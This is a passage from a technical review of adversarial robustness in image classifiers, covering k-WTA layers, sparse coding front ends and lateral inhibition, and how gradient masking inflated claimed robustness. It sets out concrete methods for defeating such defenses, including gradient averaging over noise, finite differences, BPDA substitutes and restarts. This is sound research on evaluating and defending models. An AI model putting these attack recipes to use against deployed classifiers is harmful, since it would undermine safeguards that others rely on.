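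Second, they checked for a common symptom of masking, which is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. They trained another k-WTA network from a different random start and used it to make adversarial examples for the first. With ordinary training, the first network kept 71.2% accuracy on these examples, compared with 13.1% under the best white-box attack. With adversarial training, the figures were 67.2% and 50.7%. They saw no sign of the symptom, since white-box attacks were stronger in both cases.

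This test can reveal masking, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues point out that networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Examples made on an ordinary ReLU network reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy to 61.2%, working better than those made on its twin, probably because PGD also worked poorly on the twin and found few good examples to transfer.

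### Plateaus in the loss

Tramèr and colleagues tested the released CIFAR-10 networks with γ = 0.1 at a budget of 8/255. Xiao and colleagues had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, so Tramèr's group first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated strongly from step to step and did not rise reliably. PGD still found some adversarial examples, but apparently by chance.

Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the logit margin as they moved a short way from a clean image in a random direction. The margin formed a series of nearly flat plateaus separated by jumps, even though the plot covered changes of at most 0.1% of the pixel range, about a thirtieth of the budget. A gradient describes only the slight slope of the plateau where it was computed, but the attack has to cross many plateaus.

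Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) quantify this kind of inspection in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They compute the loss at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 of the image and average the relative change from the loss at the image itself. An average of 10% or more raises a warning. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows perturbations over a thousand times as large, so a loss that changes this much within 0.001 gives PGD little guidance. To fix this, they average the loss over random perturbations of the input.

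Spiky losses also occur without winner-take-all layers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted that defense's loss over a plane with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example, and found many local minima that would trap gradient descent.

### Averaging over nearby images

The successful attack replaced the gradient at one point with an estimate from 20,000 nearby points. At each step, Tramèr and colleagues:

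1. drew random perturbations δ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel,
2. evaluated the network at both x + δ and x − δ,
3. combined the results into one average direction for the step.

They repeated this for 100 steps, for a total of two million evaluations per image. EOT similarly averages over a model's randomness, but a k-WTA network is deterministic, so here the attacker adds the randomness. The noise is as large as the perturbation budget, so it spans many plateaus. Averaging largely cancels the individual jumps in the loss and leaves its overall trend.

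Tramèr and colleagues describe the method in two ways that are not equivalent. Their formula averages the input gradients at the nearby points:

g(x) ∝ Σ [∇ₓL(x + δ, y) + ∇ₓL(x − δ, y)].

Their text instead proposes a black-box attack that needs only loss values and estimates the gradient from finite differences. The usual estimate of that kind is

g(x) ∝ Σ δ · [L(x + δ, y) − L(x − δ, y)],

which adds up the perturbations, each weighted by how much it raises the loss.

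The three-unit layer shows how an average of gradients differs from a finite difference. Near x = 0.499, the margin has slope +1 at 0.399 and −3 at 0.599, so the average gradient is −1. The margins at those points are 0.899 and −1.297, so the finite difference is −2.196/0.2, or about −11. An attacker using either estimate would correctly raise x, but only the finite difference includes the jump, which contributes −10 of the −11. If the margin were flat on both sides of the jump, the average gradient would be zero and only the finite difference would show which way to move x. The formula divides by the standard deviation of the noise, which fits finite differences better than an average of gradients, so it may contain an error.

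This attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Nearly every test image therefore had a decision boundary within 8/255. Xiao and colleagues' objection to BPDA didn't apply, because the attack ran the real network at every point and smoothed only the final result. It never replaced a k-WTA layer with a smooth approximation, so no errors could build up from layer to layer.

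*Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, repeats the experiment on a small scale. It tests an adversarially trained k-WTA network on only five CIFAR-10 images, so the results are just an illustration. The network classified all five correctly under 100 steps of PGD from the Foolbox library, three when the attack kept the best point it had visited, and one when the attack used gradient estimates from 300 nearby points.

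The drop from five to three comes from changing which point the attack returns, not from better gradients. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used libraries, including Foolbox, returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the network. When the loss is jagged, an attack can easily reach a misclassified point and leave it at the next step. Xiao and colleagues used Foolbox, so part of their reported robustness may come from this flaw if their version had it.

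### Why adversarial training got worse

Ordinary adversarial training had kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. With k-WTA, almost none of that benefit remained.

Xiao and colleagues used eight steps of PGD to generate the training examples. On a k-WTA network, PGD often ends on an arbitrary plateau, even if much worse images are nearby. The network then learns to classify the images PGD found but never trains on the worse ones, so PGD is too weak for both training and evaluating the network. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other defenses that use adversarial training.

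Adversarial training can even encourage gradient masking, because the loss on PGD images falls both when the decision boundary moves away from them and when PGD gets worse at finding errors. Xiao and colleagues' own plots fit this account, since after adversarial training the loss varied over a smaller range but its surface was still spiky.

The layer may also create new adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the jumps could produce wrong labels for inputs that a smoother network would confidently get right. They did not test this separately, and the weak training attack alone could explain the result.

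### An independent black-box test

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested whether k-WTA helps against attackers who cannot see its gradients. Their attacker labels training images by querying the defended network, trains an ordinary convolutional network on those labels, and attacks this imitation. They varied the attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 100%. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing.

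In almost all cases, the k-WTA network did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the slight deficit on CIFAR-10 to a software difference that lowered the k-WTA network's clean accuracy. By contrast, in Xiao and colleagues' transfer test, k-WTA kept 62.6% accuracy and ReLU 18.9%. That advantage may have depended on the VGG-19 network used to generate the examples.

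### Random and local winners

Local winner-take-all divides a layer into small groups and keeps one winner in each. Xiao and colleagues tried it with the same share of active units, 10%, and found it less robust than k-WTA. Its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.7% with ordinary training and 46.6% with adversarial training. (Some defenses instead keep the largest coefficients of a sparse code at the network's input.)

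*Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) made the competition random. In each group, a softmax turns the units' responses into probabilities, and the network draws the winner from them each time it runs. A unit with a stronger response is more likely to win, but the same image can activate different units on different runs. The full model also learns a probability for each connection and switches connections on or off at random.

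They tested each component on MNIST without adversarial training. The table gives results for one of their networks under PGD at a budget of 0.3 and under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Hidden units | Random connections | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 8.2% | 54% |
| Largest response wins | No | 30.2% | 80% |
| Largest response wins | Yes | 89.0% | 92% |
| Random winner | No | 90.0% | 99% |
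| Random winner | Yes | 93.5% | 99% |

Choosing the largest response added 22 points under PGD. Adding either source of randomness raised accuracy to about 90%, although one changes the winners and the other changes the connections. This suggests that randomness itself stopped the attack. Panousis and colleagues similarly concluded that the randomness prevented the attacker from using the gradient, because the logits showed only small and inconsistent changes during a PGD attack on one image. They count this as a strength, but it is also a sign of gradient masking.

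They took their attacks from the evaluation of an earlier defense based on error-correcting codes, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken. They also report larger distances to the decision boundary, measured with DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly steps to the boundary of a linear approximation of the model, so misleading gradients can inflate these distances too.

The follow-up *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) combined random winners with adversarial training and reported very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The attack in the last column is AutoAttack's version of PGD with the DLR loss, with each gradient averaged over 20 random draws.

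| Network width | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Averaged gradients, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.00% | 81.87% | 74.71% | 76.15% |
| 5 | 91.88% | 83.4% | 81.22% | 77.65% |
| 10 | 92.26% | 84.3% | 82.60% | 79.00% |

A ReLU network of width 10 with the same adversarial training scored 55.78% under PGD, and the best competing method in Panousis and colleagues' comparison scored 65.88% under AutoAttack. The averaged attack is a serious attempt to handle the randomness, and they call the resulting drop negligible. This is the best evidence for these networks, but there are three reasons for caution.

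Twenty draws may be too few for a network that picks a winner in every group at every image position. The k-WTA attack needed a thousand times as many points, though it averaged over a different kind of variation. At width 1, plain AutoAttack reduced accuracy more than the averaged attack did. One of AutoAttack's other attacks may have found examples that the averaged gradients missed. Repeated attacks also give a random network more chances to misclassify an image.

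The third problem is that averaging can leave out part of the gradient. A small change to the image alters both the outputs of the current winners and each unit's probability of winning. An attack that differentiates only through the winners already drawn misses the change in probabilities, however many draws it averages. This omission corresponds to the jump that an average of slopes misses in a k-WTA layer. Finite differences of the average loss would include both effects. Panousis and colleagues do not state how their attack handled the random choice.

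AutoAttack cannot settle the question. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks, which have no component expected to shatter the gradient, and discusses what this means for automatic tests such as AutoAttack. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) repeats the random-winner results as state of the art, but it lists the networks as its own work, so it is not an independent check. As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have re-tested these networks.

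### Softer competition and selected experts

Competition between units need not produce jumps. *SoftHebb* (Moraitis, 2021) uses a soft winner-take-all, in which no unit wins outright. Shallow networks trained this way were more robust to noise and adversarial attacks than those trained with standard backpropagation. The attacks that worked best against SoftHebb also produced images that confuse people. This is a modest sign of real robustness, since changing what an image appears to show probably takes a large perturbation. These results may not carry over to deep networks.

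Other networks select whole groups of layers instead of single units. In a mixture of experts, a small router scores several subnetworks and passes the image only to the k highest-scoring ones, so a change in the ranking can make the output jump. *Robust Experts* (2025) put such layers into convolutional networks and found that two experts instead of one consistently improved robust accuracy, especially with adversarial training. In the k-WTA experiments, lowering the share of active units to about 10% had appeared to improve robustness. The two designs differ too much to compare directly, but the gain from a second expert is harder to attribute to masking, because a less selective router should make the output jump less.

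## Sparse coding and lateral inhibition

A k-WTA layer's output jumps when one winner replaces another. Sparse coding also sets most units to zero, but each unit's response shrinks gradually to zero, so the output changes continuously. Sparse coding is therefore a better candidate than k-WTA for moving the decision boundary while leaving the gradient usable.

### How the units compete

Sparse coding describes an image as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. If the columns of a matrix Φ hold the features, and a_i is the amount of feature i in the image, the code a is the one that minimizes

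E(a) = ½ ‖x − Φa‖₂² + λ Σ |a_i|.

The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct the image, and the second penalizes activity. The constant λ sets the balance between them. When the dictionary has more features than the image has pixels, as it often does, many different codes can reproduce the image, and the penalty favours a sparse one.

The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Christopher Rozell and colleagues introduced in 2008, finds this code with a network of units that inhibit each other. In the version that Paiton and colleagues use, unit k has an internal state u_k, which changes at a rate proportional to

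Φ_k · x − Σ (Φ_k · Φ_n) a_n − u_k, with the sum over all n ≠ k.

The better the image matches a unit's feature, the more strongly it drives that unit. Every other active unit inhibits that unit in proportion to the inhibiting unit's response and the overlap between their features. The unit's output is a_k = max(0, u_k − λ), so weakly driven units output zero.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the threshold λ is 0.1, and the two features are Φ₁ = (1, 0) and Φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. The image (1, 0) matches the first feature exactly but also drives the second unit by 0.6. Without inhibition, the units would respond with 0.9 and 0.5. In the LCA, the first unit's response of 0.9 inhibits the second by 0.54, which leaves the second unit's state at 0.06. This is below the threshold, so only the first unit responds.

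Once the network has settled, the gradient has a simple form. If Φ_A holds the features of the active units, their responses are

a_A = (Φ_AᵀΦ_A)⁻¹ (Φ_Aᵀx − λ),

and the Jacobian is (Φ_AᵀΦ_A)⁻¹Φ_Aᵀ for as long as the same units stay active. A unit that joins or leaves the active set does so with a response of zero, so the code has a kink there, like a ReLU. An attacker can use this formula or backpropagate through every step of the settling process, of which Paiton and colleagues' standard network has 75. The formula is exact only if the network has fully settled. Backpropagation differentiates what the network really computes, but it multiplies a long chain of derivatives, which can vanish. Engineers also build ordinary deep networks by unfolding a sparse coding algorithm, so that each step becomes a layer, and Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Adversarial Attacks On Deep Unfolded Networks For Sparse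 Coding*, examine how existing attacks and defenses work on these.

### Curved surfaces of equal response

Paiton and colleagues base their argument on the shape of a unit's equal-response surface, the set of images that produce the same response in that unit. An ordinary unit applies a ReLU or sigmoid to a weighted sum of the pixels, so this surface is flat and perpendicular to the unit's weight vector. Changing the image along this surface doesn't change the unit's response, no matter how little the result resembles the unit's feature.

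Inhibition curves a unit's equal-response surface. In the two-pixel example, suppose we change the image from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4), at right angles to the first feature. An ordinary unit with the same weights and threshold would still respond with 0.9. In the LCA, the second unit becomes active when the second pixel value passes 0.05, and at 0.4 its inhibition has reduced the first unit's response to 0.64. To bring the response back to 0.9, we have to raise the first pixel value to 1.26. The surface therefore curves away from the origin, in the direction of the feature.

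The gradient is at right angles to this surface, so the curvature changes the direction of an attack. At (1, 0.4), the gradient of the first unit's response is (1, 0) for the ordinary unit and (1, −0.75) for the LCA unit. An attacker can excite the ordinary unit by adding only its feature. Attacking the LCA unit also involves removing whatever excites its competitors, so the image moves towards the feature and then along it. If the features are meaningful parts of images, such as pen strokes, the perturbation should look meaningful too.

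Paiton and colleagues tested how general the curvature is by training networks with dictionaries of different sizes on natural images. For each size, they measured the responses of 100 units in 600 planes per unit. The surfaces curved outward in nearly all the planes that matter for real images, and curved more in networks with larger dictionaries.

The curvature determines the direction of a perturbation but doesn't make it larger. Starting from (1, 0), an attacker who wants to reduce the first unit's response from 0.9 to 0.6 needs an l2 perturbation of 0.30 for the ordinary unit and 0.27 for the LCA unit, because inhibition from the second unit also lowers the response. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not directly address the size of the perturbation, so their argument about size depends on their experiments.

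### Attacks that stop at 90% confidence

Paiton and colleagues trained pairs of fully connected networks on MNIST and on cropped grayscale CIFAR-10 images. One network in each pair had an LCA first layer, trained without labels, and the other had ordinary units. The two networks in each pair had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy. On MNIST, the smallest pair scored 98.45% with the LCA and 98.40% without it. On the CIFAR-10 images, the LCA networks were slightly less accurate, scoring 56% to 69%, compared with 61% to 71% for the ordinary networks.

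The attack picked a random wrong label for each of the 10,000 test images and followed the gradient towards it in steps of 0.005, for up to 500 steps. It did not cap the size of the perturbation, and it stopped when the network assigned the wrong label a probability of 90%. Paiton and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the resulting image and the original. This difference was larger for the LCA network in all but one comparison, though the advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and in deeper networks. The altered MNIST digits often resembled the target digit, as expected from the argument about curvature, but the altered CIFAR-10 images showed no recognizable trace of the target class.

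The attacks always reached 90%, so the gradients can't have been useless. As a further check for masking, Paiton and colleagues inspected the gradient values by hand for every model and attack. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on one pair of MNIST networks and got very similar results.

An attack that must reach 90% confidence in the wrong class has to go past the decision boundary. With two classes, the wrong class's logit must exceed the correct class's by ln 9, or about 2.2. Suppose two networks have the same boundary, but beyond it this difference grows by 10 per unit of distance in one network and by 5 in the other. The attack then has to go 0.22 past the boundary in the first network and 0.44 in the second. Rescaled logits can therefore look like extra robustness in this test.

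Because the scale of the logits is arbitrary, Paiton and colleagues divided each network's logits by a constant, chosen so that confidence matched accuracy on the test images about equally well for both networks in a pair. This removes an overall difference in scale, but it does not ensure that the logits rise equally fast along the path of an attack, and the Carlini–Wagner comparison also used the distance at 90% confidence. The researchers state that they did not assess where the decision boundary lies. The distance at which the label first changed in the same attacks would have been much more direct evidence.

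*LCANets* later put an LCA-style layer at the front of convolutional networks and reported significantly higher accuracy than standard networks on corrupted images. It describes its attacks as the first with full knowledge of the network, which suggests that earlier versions had received little white-box testing.

### When the active features stay the same

Other work proves limits on what any perturbation can do to a sparse code. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, start with a linear classifier with weights w. They assume a known set of N orthonormal features, ψ₁ to ψ_N, can represent each image with K non-zero coefficients. A front end computes all N coefficients, keeps the K largest, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image.

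Without the front end, an l-infinity attacker with budget ε can shift the classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁. If the front end keeps the same K features when the input is perturbed, only the part of the perturbation along those features reaches the classifier. An attacker who knows about the front end can then shift the score by at most ε times the l1 norm of the part of w along those features. For randomly drawn weights, this is roughly K/N of the original shift. In the earlier MNIST example, where 784 pixels shifted a score by 3.92, keeping 3% of the coefficients would reduce the shift to about 0.12.

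This is a real gain in boundary distance. The front end leaves an exactly sparse image unchanged, so the margin stays the same while the largest possible shift shrinks, whereas rescaling would have shrunk both. However, the size of the gain depends on assuming random weights. A trained classifier may rely mostly on the features that survive, in which case removing the others protects it much less.

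The same K features are certain to be kept if the smallest coefficient among them exceeds 2ε · max‖ψ_k‖₁. A perturbation can change any coefficient by at most ε‖ψ_k‖₁, so it then cannot lower a kept coefficient and raise a discarded one enough to swap their order. The condition is easier to meet with features that cover few pixels. A feature spread evenly over 784 pixels has an l1 norm of 28, so at ε = 0.1 every kept coefficient would have to exceed 5.6. With 24 coefficients kept, about 3% of the total, the image would need an l2 norm above 27. An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 28, so the guarantee almost never applies to spread-out features at this ε.

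Spread-out features work better against an attacker who changes a few pixels by any amount, for example with a small sticker. Changing one pixel by 1 moves the coefficient of an evenly spread feature by only 1/28. In 2018, Mitali Bafna, Jack Murtagh and Nikhil Vyas built a defense on this idea using a sparse Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. As Gopalakrishnan and colleagues explain, the defense treats the altered pixels as errors to correct, and recovery algorithms provably return a good estimate of the original image. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented it in 2020, along with twelve other defenses. This is consistent with the proof, which only bounds the error in the recovered image. The label can still change if the classifier's decision boundary is closer to the original image than that bound.

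Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, prove a guarantee that does extend to the label. Their model minimizes E to compute a code, whose coefficients can be positive or negative, and passes the code to a linear classifier. Training adjusts both the dictionary and the classifier.

Let r = x − Φa be the part of the image that the code does not reconstruct. At the minimum, every active feature satisfies |Φ_i · r| = λ, while an inactive one can have a smaller value. The difference λ − |Φ_i · r| is therefore a feature's slack, or how far it is from becoming active. The encoder gap τ_s is the (s + 1)-th smallest slack, so a large gap means that all but s features are far from activation.

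In the two-pixel example, the image (1, 0) leaves r = (0.1, 0). The second feature's value is 0.06, so its slack, which is the encoder gap for s = 1, is 0.04. Sulam and colleagues prove that the code stays stable under any l2 perturbation smaller than half the gap, here 0.02. The second unit stays inactive until the perturbation reaches 0.05, so the guarantee is conservative.

Under this condition, a perturbation of length ε changes the code by at most ε/√(1 − η). The constant η measures how far any s features are from being mutually orthogonal, and is zero if they are orthogonal. If c is the largest l2 distance between the weight vectors of two classes, the logit margin can then fall by at most cε/√(1 − η). The predicted label therefore cannot change as long as

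ε ≤ min( τ_s/2, m√(1 − η)/c ),

where m is the logit margin. A constant factor on the classifier's weights cancels, as in the earlier distance estimate. The guarantee involves no attack, so a masked gradient cannot inflate it.

Paiton and colleagues' theory depends on overlap between features, because without it there is no inhibition and no curvature. In Sulam and colleagues' theory, overlap weakens the guarantee, because a small change in the image can cause one feature to replace a similar one in the code. Computing η exactly is generally intractable, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the overlaps. The crudest bound is s − 1 times the largest overlap. In a dictionary whose largest overlap is 0.054, like one in their simulations, this bound exceeds 1 at s = 20 active features and the guarantee disappears. They use a tighter bound that adds up the actual overlaps.

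The guaranteed distances are also small. No slack can exceed λ, so the guarantee cannot exceed λ/2. The MNIST models used λ = 0.2 and 0.3, which limits the guarantee to l2 distances of 0.1 and 0.15, where the theory assumes images have an l2 norm of at most 1. A larger λ raises the limit but makes the code cruder, which lowers accuracy. On 200 test digits, the share of images that the model both classified correctly and could certify was comparable to the share under randomized smoothing, a standard method that obtains guarantees by repeatedly adding noise to the input. The sparse coding guarantee needs no noise and takes one simple calculation per image.

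The supplementary material shows that the encoder gap is positive for images that are close to sparse. If λ = 4ε and noise of length ε is added to an image made of few enough features, the code activates no feature that was absent from the original, and each coefficient is off by at most 7.5ε. The maximum number of features depends on the largest overlap, and is six when that overlap is 0.054.

These results cover one layer of sparse coding and a linear classifier. Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2021), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, treat every layer of a deep network as an approximate solution to a sparse coding problem. In theory, solving each problem more accurately is more stable, but errors accumulate with depth when one layer's solution feeds the next, so they solve for all the layers at once. The proofs support the claim that sparse coding can keep the decision boundary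 away from an image, but only over short distances and in shallow models.

### A front end that keeps only signs

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, aim at the full CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They place a front end before an ordinary ResNet-32 and train the whole system on clean images only. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels and multiply each patch by 500 learned features, which gives 500 coefficients per patch.
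2. Keep the T coefficients with the largest absolute values, usually 15, and set the others to zero.
3. Set a remaining coefficient to zero if it is smaller than 3ε‖d‖₁, where d is its feature. Otherwise keep only its sign, multiplied by ‖d‖₁.
4. Pass the result through a small convolutional network, which restores the image size, and then to the classifier.

The dictionary comes from sparse coding, but at test time the units do not inhibit each other. They compete only through the selection of the T largest, as in a k-WTA layer.

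The threshold depends on ε because an l-infinity perturbation can move a coefficient by at most ε‖d‖₁. A coefficient that starts above 4ε‖d‖₁ can't fall below the threshold, and one that starts below 2ε‖d‖₁ can't reach it. Only coefficients in between can switch on or off at this step, and none can change sign. Quantization removes changes that don't cross the threshold, since a coefficient that stays above it produces exactly the same output. The selection step is less secure because, with 500 features for patches of only 48 values, many features overlap, and a perturbation can change which coefficients are among the largest 15.

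These steps block many perturbations, but they also break the gradient. The output of step 3 is constant until a coefficient switches, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. The front end is therefore a difficult case, because an attack could fail for both reasons at once.

The next table compares it with an undefended network and two adversarially trained ones, all with the same classifier design. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The white-box attacks used 40 steps and 100 random restarts. The last column gives the mean l2 size of the perturbations found by an attack that uses only the predicted label.

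| Model | Clean | PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | PGD, l2 0.6 | PGD, l1 30 | Label-only attack, mean l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 43.27% | 52.09% | 19.98% | 0.88 |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 45.79% | 51.35% | 21.15% | 0.91 |
| Sparse front end, T = 15 | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% | 3.04 |

Under the l-infinity attack, the front end is about 6 points less robust than adversarial training, but under the label-only attack, its boundary appears to be more than three times as far away. The choice of norm explains part of this discrepancy, because the two comparison networks were trained only on l-infinity perturbations, and such training often helps less in other norms. But the front end leads by only about 8 points under the white-box l2 attack, so the norm alone can't explain a threefold difference in distance.

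The label-only attack's mean distance of 3.04 is probably much too high. A perturbation within the l-infinity budget of 8/255 has an l2 norm of at most 1.74, and PGD left only 37.33% of images correctly classified at that budget. Nearly 63% of images can therefore be misclassified within an l2 distance of 1.74. For the true mean to be 3.04, the remaining images would have to be about 5 away from an error on average. More likely, the label-only attack failed to find the nearest errors. Such attacks move along the decision boundary in small steps, which is difficult if the boundary is jagged.

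HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, supports this reading. Its mean distance was 3.43 for the front end and 2.08 for the adversarially trained network. The first attack had found perturbations of 0.88 on the adversarially trained network, so HopSkipJump's distances can be more than twice as long as necessary even for a conventional model. The front end's apparent advantage fell from a factor of 3.5 to 1.6 when only the attack changed.

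A third black-box attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. It succeeded on every image against the other three models, but on only 7% against the front end. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that changing one pixel hardly ever alters the code, so the estimated gradient is useless, and they do not count the result as evidence of security.

### Substitutes and restarts

Bakiskan and colleagues attacked the front end using PGD with substitutes on the backward pass, as in BPDA. For the threshold and quantization, they tried the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged, and a smooth curve that approximates the steps, which worked better. For the selection of the 15 largest coefficients, they also let the gradient reach coefficients that had narrowly missed selection, so that the attack could try to bring them into the top 15. Including the top 30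 generally worked better than including more.

The number of random restarts mattered more than either substitute. The figures below are for T = 15 at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Restarts | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the top 15 | 1 | 1,000 (smaller) | 57.13% |
| Gradient through the top 15 | 10 | 40 | 46.89% |
| Gradient through the top 30 | 10 | 40 | 44.55% |
| Gradient through the top 15 | 100 | 40 | 38.43% |
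| Gradient through the top 30 | 100 | 40 | 37.33% |

Raising the number of restarts from 10 to 100 reduced accuracy by about 8.5 points with the gradient through the top 15 and by about 7 points with the top 30. A single long run was a far weaker attack than ten short ones, despite taking more steps in total. If the gradient reliably pointed toward adversarial examples, more steps should help and the starting point should matter little, as in the conventional networks that Mądry and colleagues tested. Here the attack's success seems to depend partly on where it starts, as PGD's did against k-WTA. There is no evidence that accuracy would have stopped falling beyond 100 restarts, so 37.33% is probably well above the true robust accuracy.

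The best substitute also varied between models. Including extra coefficients strengthened the attack with 100 restarts for T = 5, reducing accuracy from 36.66% to 32.83%, but weakened it for T = 20, where accuracy rose from 32.63% to 37.25%.

Bakiskan and colleagues also tried averaging the gradient over 40 nearby points, which reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They count this as a sign that their gradients were adequate. But the points were all within one attack step of the image, normally an eighth of the budget. The attack that broke k-WTA used far more points, spread over a much wider area. A much stronger test of this front end would be to take finite differences over the full budget, changing many pixels at once, because these would also include the jumps.

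Some of the evaluation's results are encouraging. Accuracy fell to zero at large enough budgets, as it should. The front end also kept 37% accuracy under 100 restarts without adversarial training, while k-WTA networks trained in the ordinary way had scored about 13% under much weaker attacks. Some of the front end's robustness is probably real, since the threshold blocks many small perturbations regardless of the attack, but it is unclear how much.

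### Inhibition tested with FGSM or noise

Other studies of lateral inhibition used tests that are too weak to tell genuine robustness from rescaled gradients. *Gradient Mask* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies inhibition to the gradients that update the weights during training. Its name does not refer to gradient masking. At each layer, a Mexican-hat filter compares the gradients at neighbouring positions, and the method sets the least important half of the gradients to zero. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.2% to 80.26%. A ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet also resisted FGSM better than one trained normally.

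At test time the network is an ordinary ResNet, so its design gives no reason to expect misleading gradients. An attacker should still check that the inhibition is switched off, because otherwise the backward pass would discard half the positions in many layers. Even with correct gradients, the improvement under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness until someone repeats the test with PGD. FGSM takes only one step, and Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks had withstood it almost perfectly.

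*ConwayNet*, from November 2026, bases its inhibition on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. For each unit, a rule that training can't change computes the average activity of the eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input. Quiet units get their output from one smooth function of this average, active units from another, and units in between from a mixture of the two.

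In tests that added random noise to images, a small convolutional network's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.7%, but mixing a blurred copy of each layer's input into its output achieved between 87.2% and 90.9%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from local averaging. Averaging eight independent noise values reduces their typical size by a factor of about 2.8, but it does not shrink a perturbation that shifts all eight pixels in the same direction. An attacker can choose such a perturbation, so these gains may not carry over to adversarial examples.

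A second test pasted a bright square at a random position on MNIST digits. A 10 × 10 square changed 17.0% of correct answers with inhibition and 21.3% without it. In another test, noise on the digit reduced the accuracy of the network with inhibition to 60.5%, while noise on the same number of background pixels left it at 96.3%. Background noise hurt the ordinary network more. Inhibition thus made this network rely more on the digit, as Paiton and colleagues hoped, but an attacker can still alter the digit's pixels.

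Anyone who attacks *ConwayNet* with gradients needs to check how the software computes them. The convolutional network normalizes each image before applying the rule, and the standard backward pass treats the image's mean and spread as constants. Differentiating through them changed the size of the gradient by a median of 48% to 75%, depending on the dataset, but hardly changed which pixels had the largest gradients. In the fully connected version, almost the entire input gradient passes through the fixed rule. Removing the rule's contribution reduced the average gradient per pixel from about 4 × 10⁻² to 4 × 10⁻¹³. An attack that treated the rule as a constant would therefore have almost no gradient to follow, and its failure would not be evidence about the decision boundary.

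## Replacing and averaging gradients in an attack

If a layer has no usable gradient, an attacker can substitute a different gradient. If random choices change the gradient on every run, the attacker can average it over many runs. Athalye and colleagues used both methods to break the ICLR defenses in 2018.

### A substitute on the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) changes only how the attacker computes the gradient. Suppose a layer g has no useful derivative, and s is a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. The attacker repeats four steps:

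1. Run the current image through the real network, including g.
2. Pass the gradient of the loss backward as usual, but at g use the derivative of s.
3. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient.
4. Run the unmodified network on the new image, and count a success only if its label is wrong.

As with Brendel and Bethge's lower-gain copy, a poor substitute can't produce a false success. BPDA's steps are less accurate than steps along a true gradient, so it often needs more of them.

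It may seem simpler to put s in place of g in both directions and attack the resulting smooth network. Athalye and colleagues found this completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. A small example shows what can go wrong. A thresholding layer outputs t = 1 if a pixel value x exceeds 0.5, and t = 0 otherwise. A ReLU follows, and the logit margin is

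m = max(0, 0.3 − t) − 0.1.

The image has x = 0.48, and the budget is 0.031. The substitute is the sigmoid σ(10(x − 0.5)), whose slope at 0.48 is about 2.5.

| | True gradient | BPDA | Sigmoid in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's output | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Margin | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Slope of the margin | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Result | The pixel never changes | Three steps of 0.01 take x to 0.51, and the label changes | The attack stops at once, on an image that the real network gets right |

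If the attacker uses the sigmoid in both the forward and backward passes, the ReLU's input is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the ReLU is off, although it is on in the real network. The attacker then computes the wrong margin and the wrong slope. In a deep network, errors like this can change which units are active in every later layer.

### Which substitute suits which layer

When a layer g's output resembles its input, an attacker can replace the layer with the identity function, whose derivative is 1, in the backward pass. The attacker computes the gradient of the rest of the network at g(x) and applies it directly to x. Athalye and colleagues used this method against JPEG compression and a defense that reduces the number of brightness levels.

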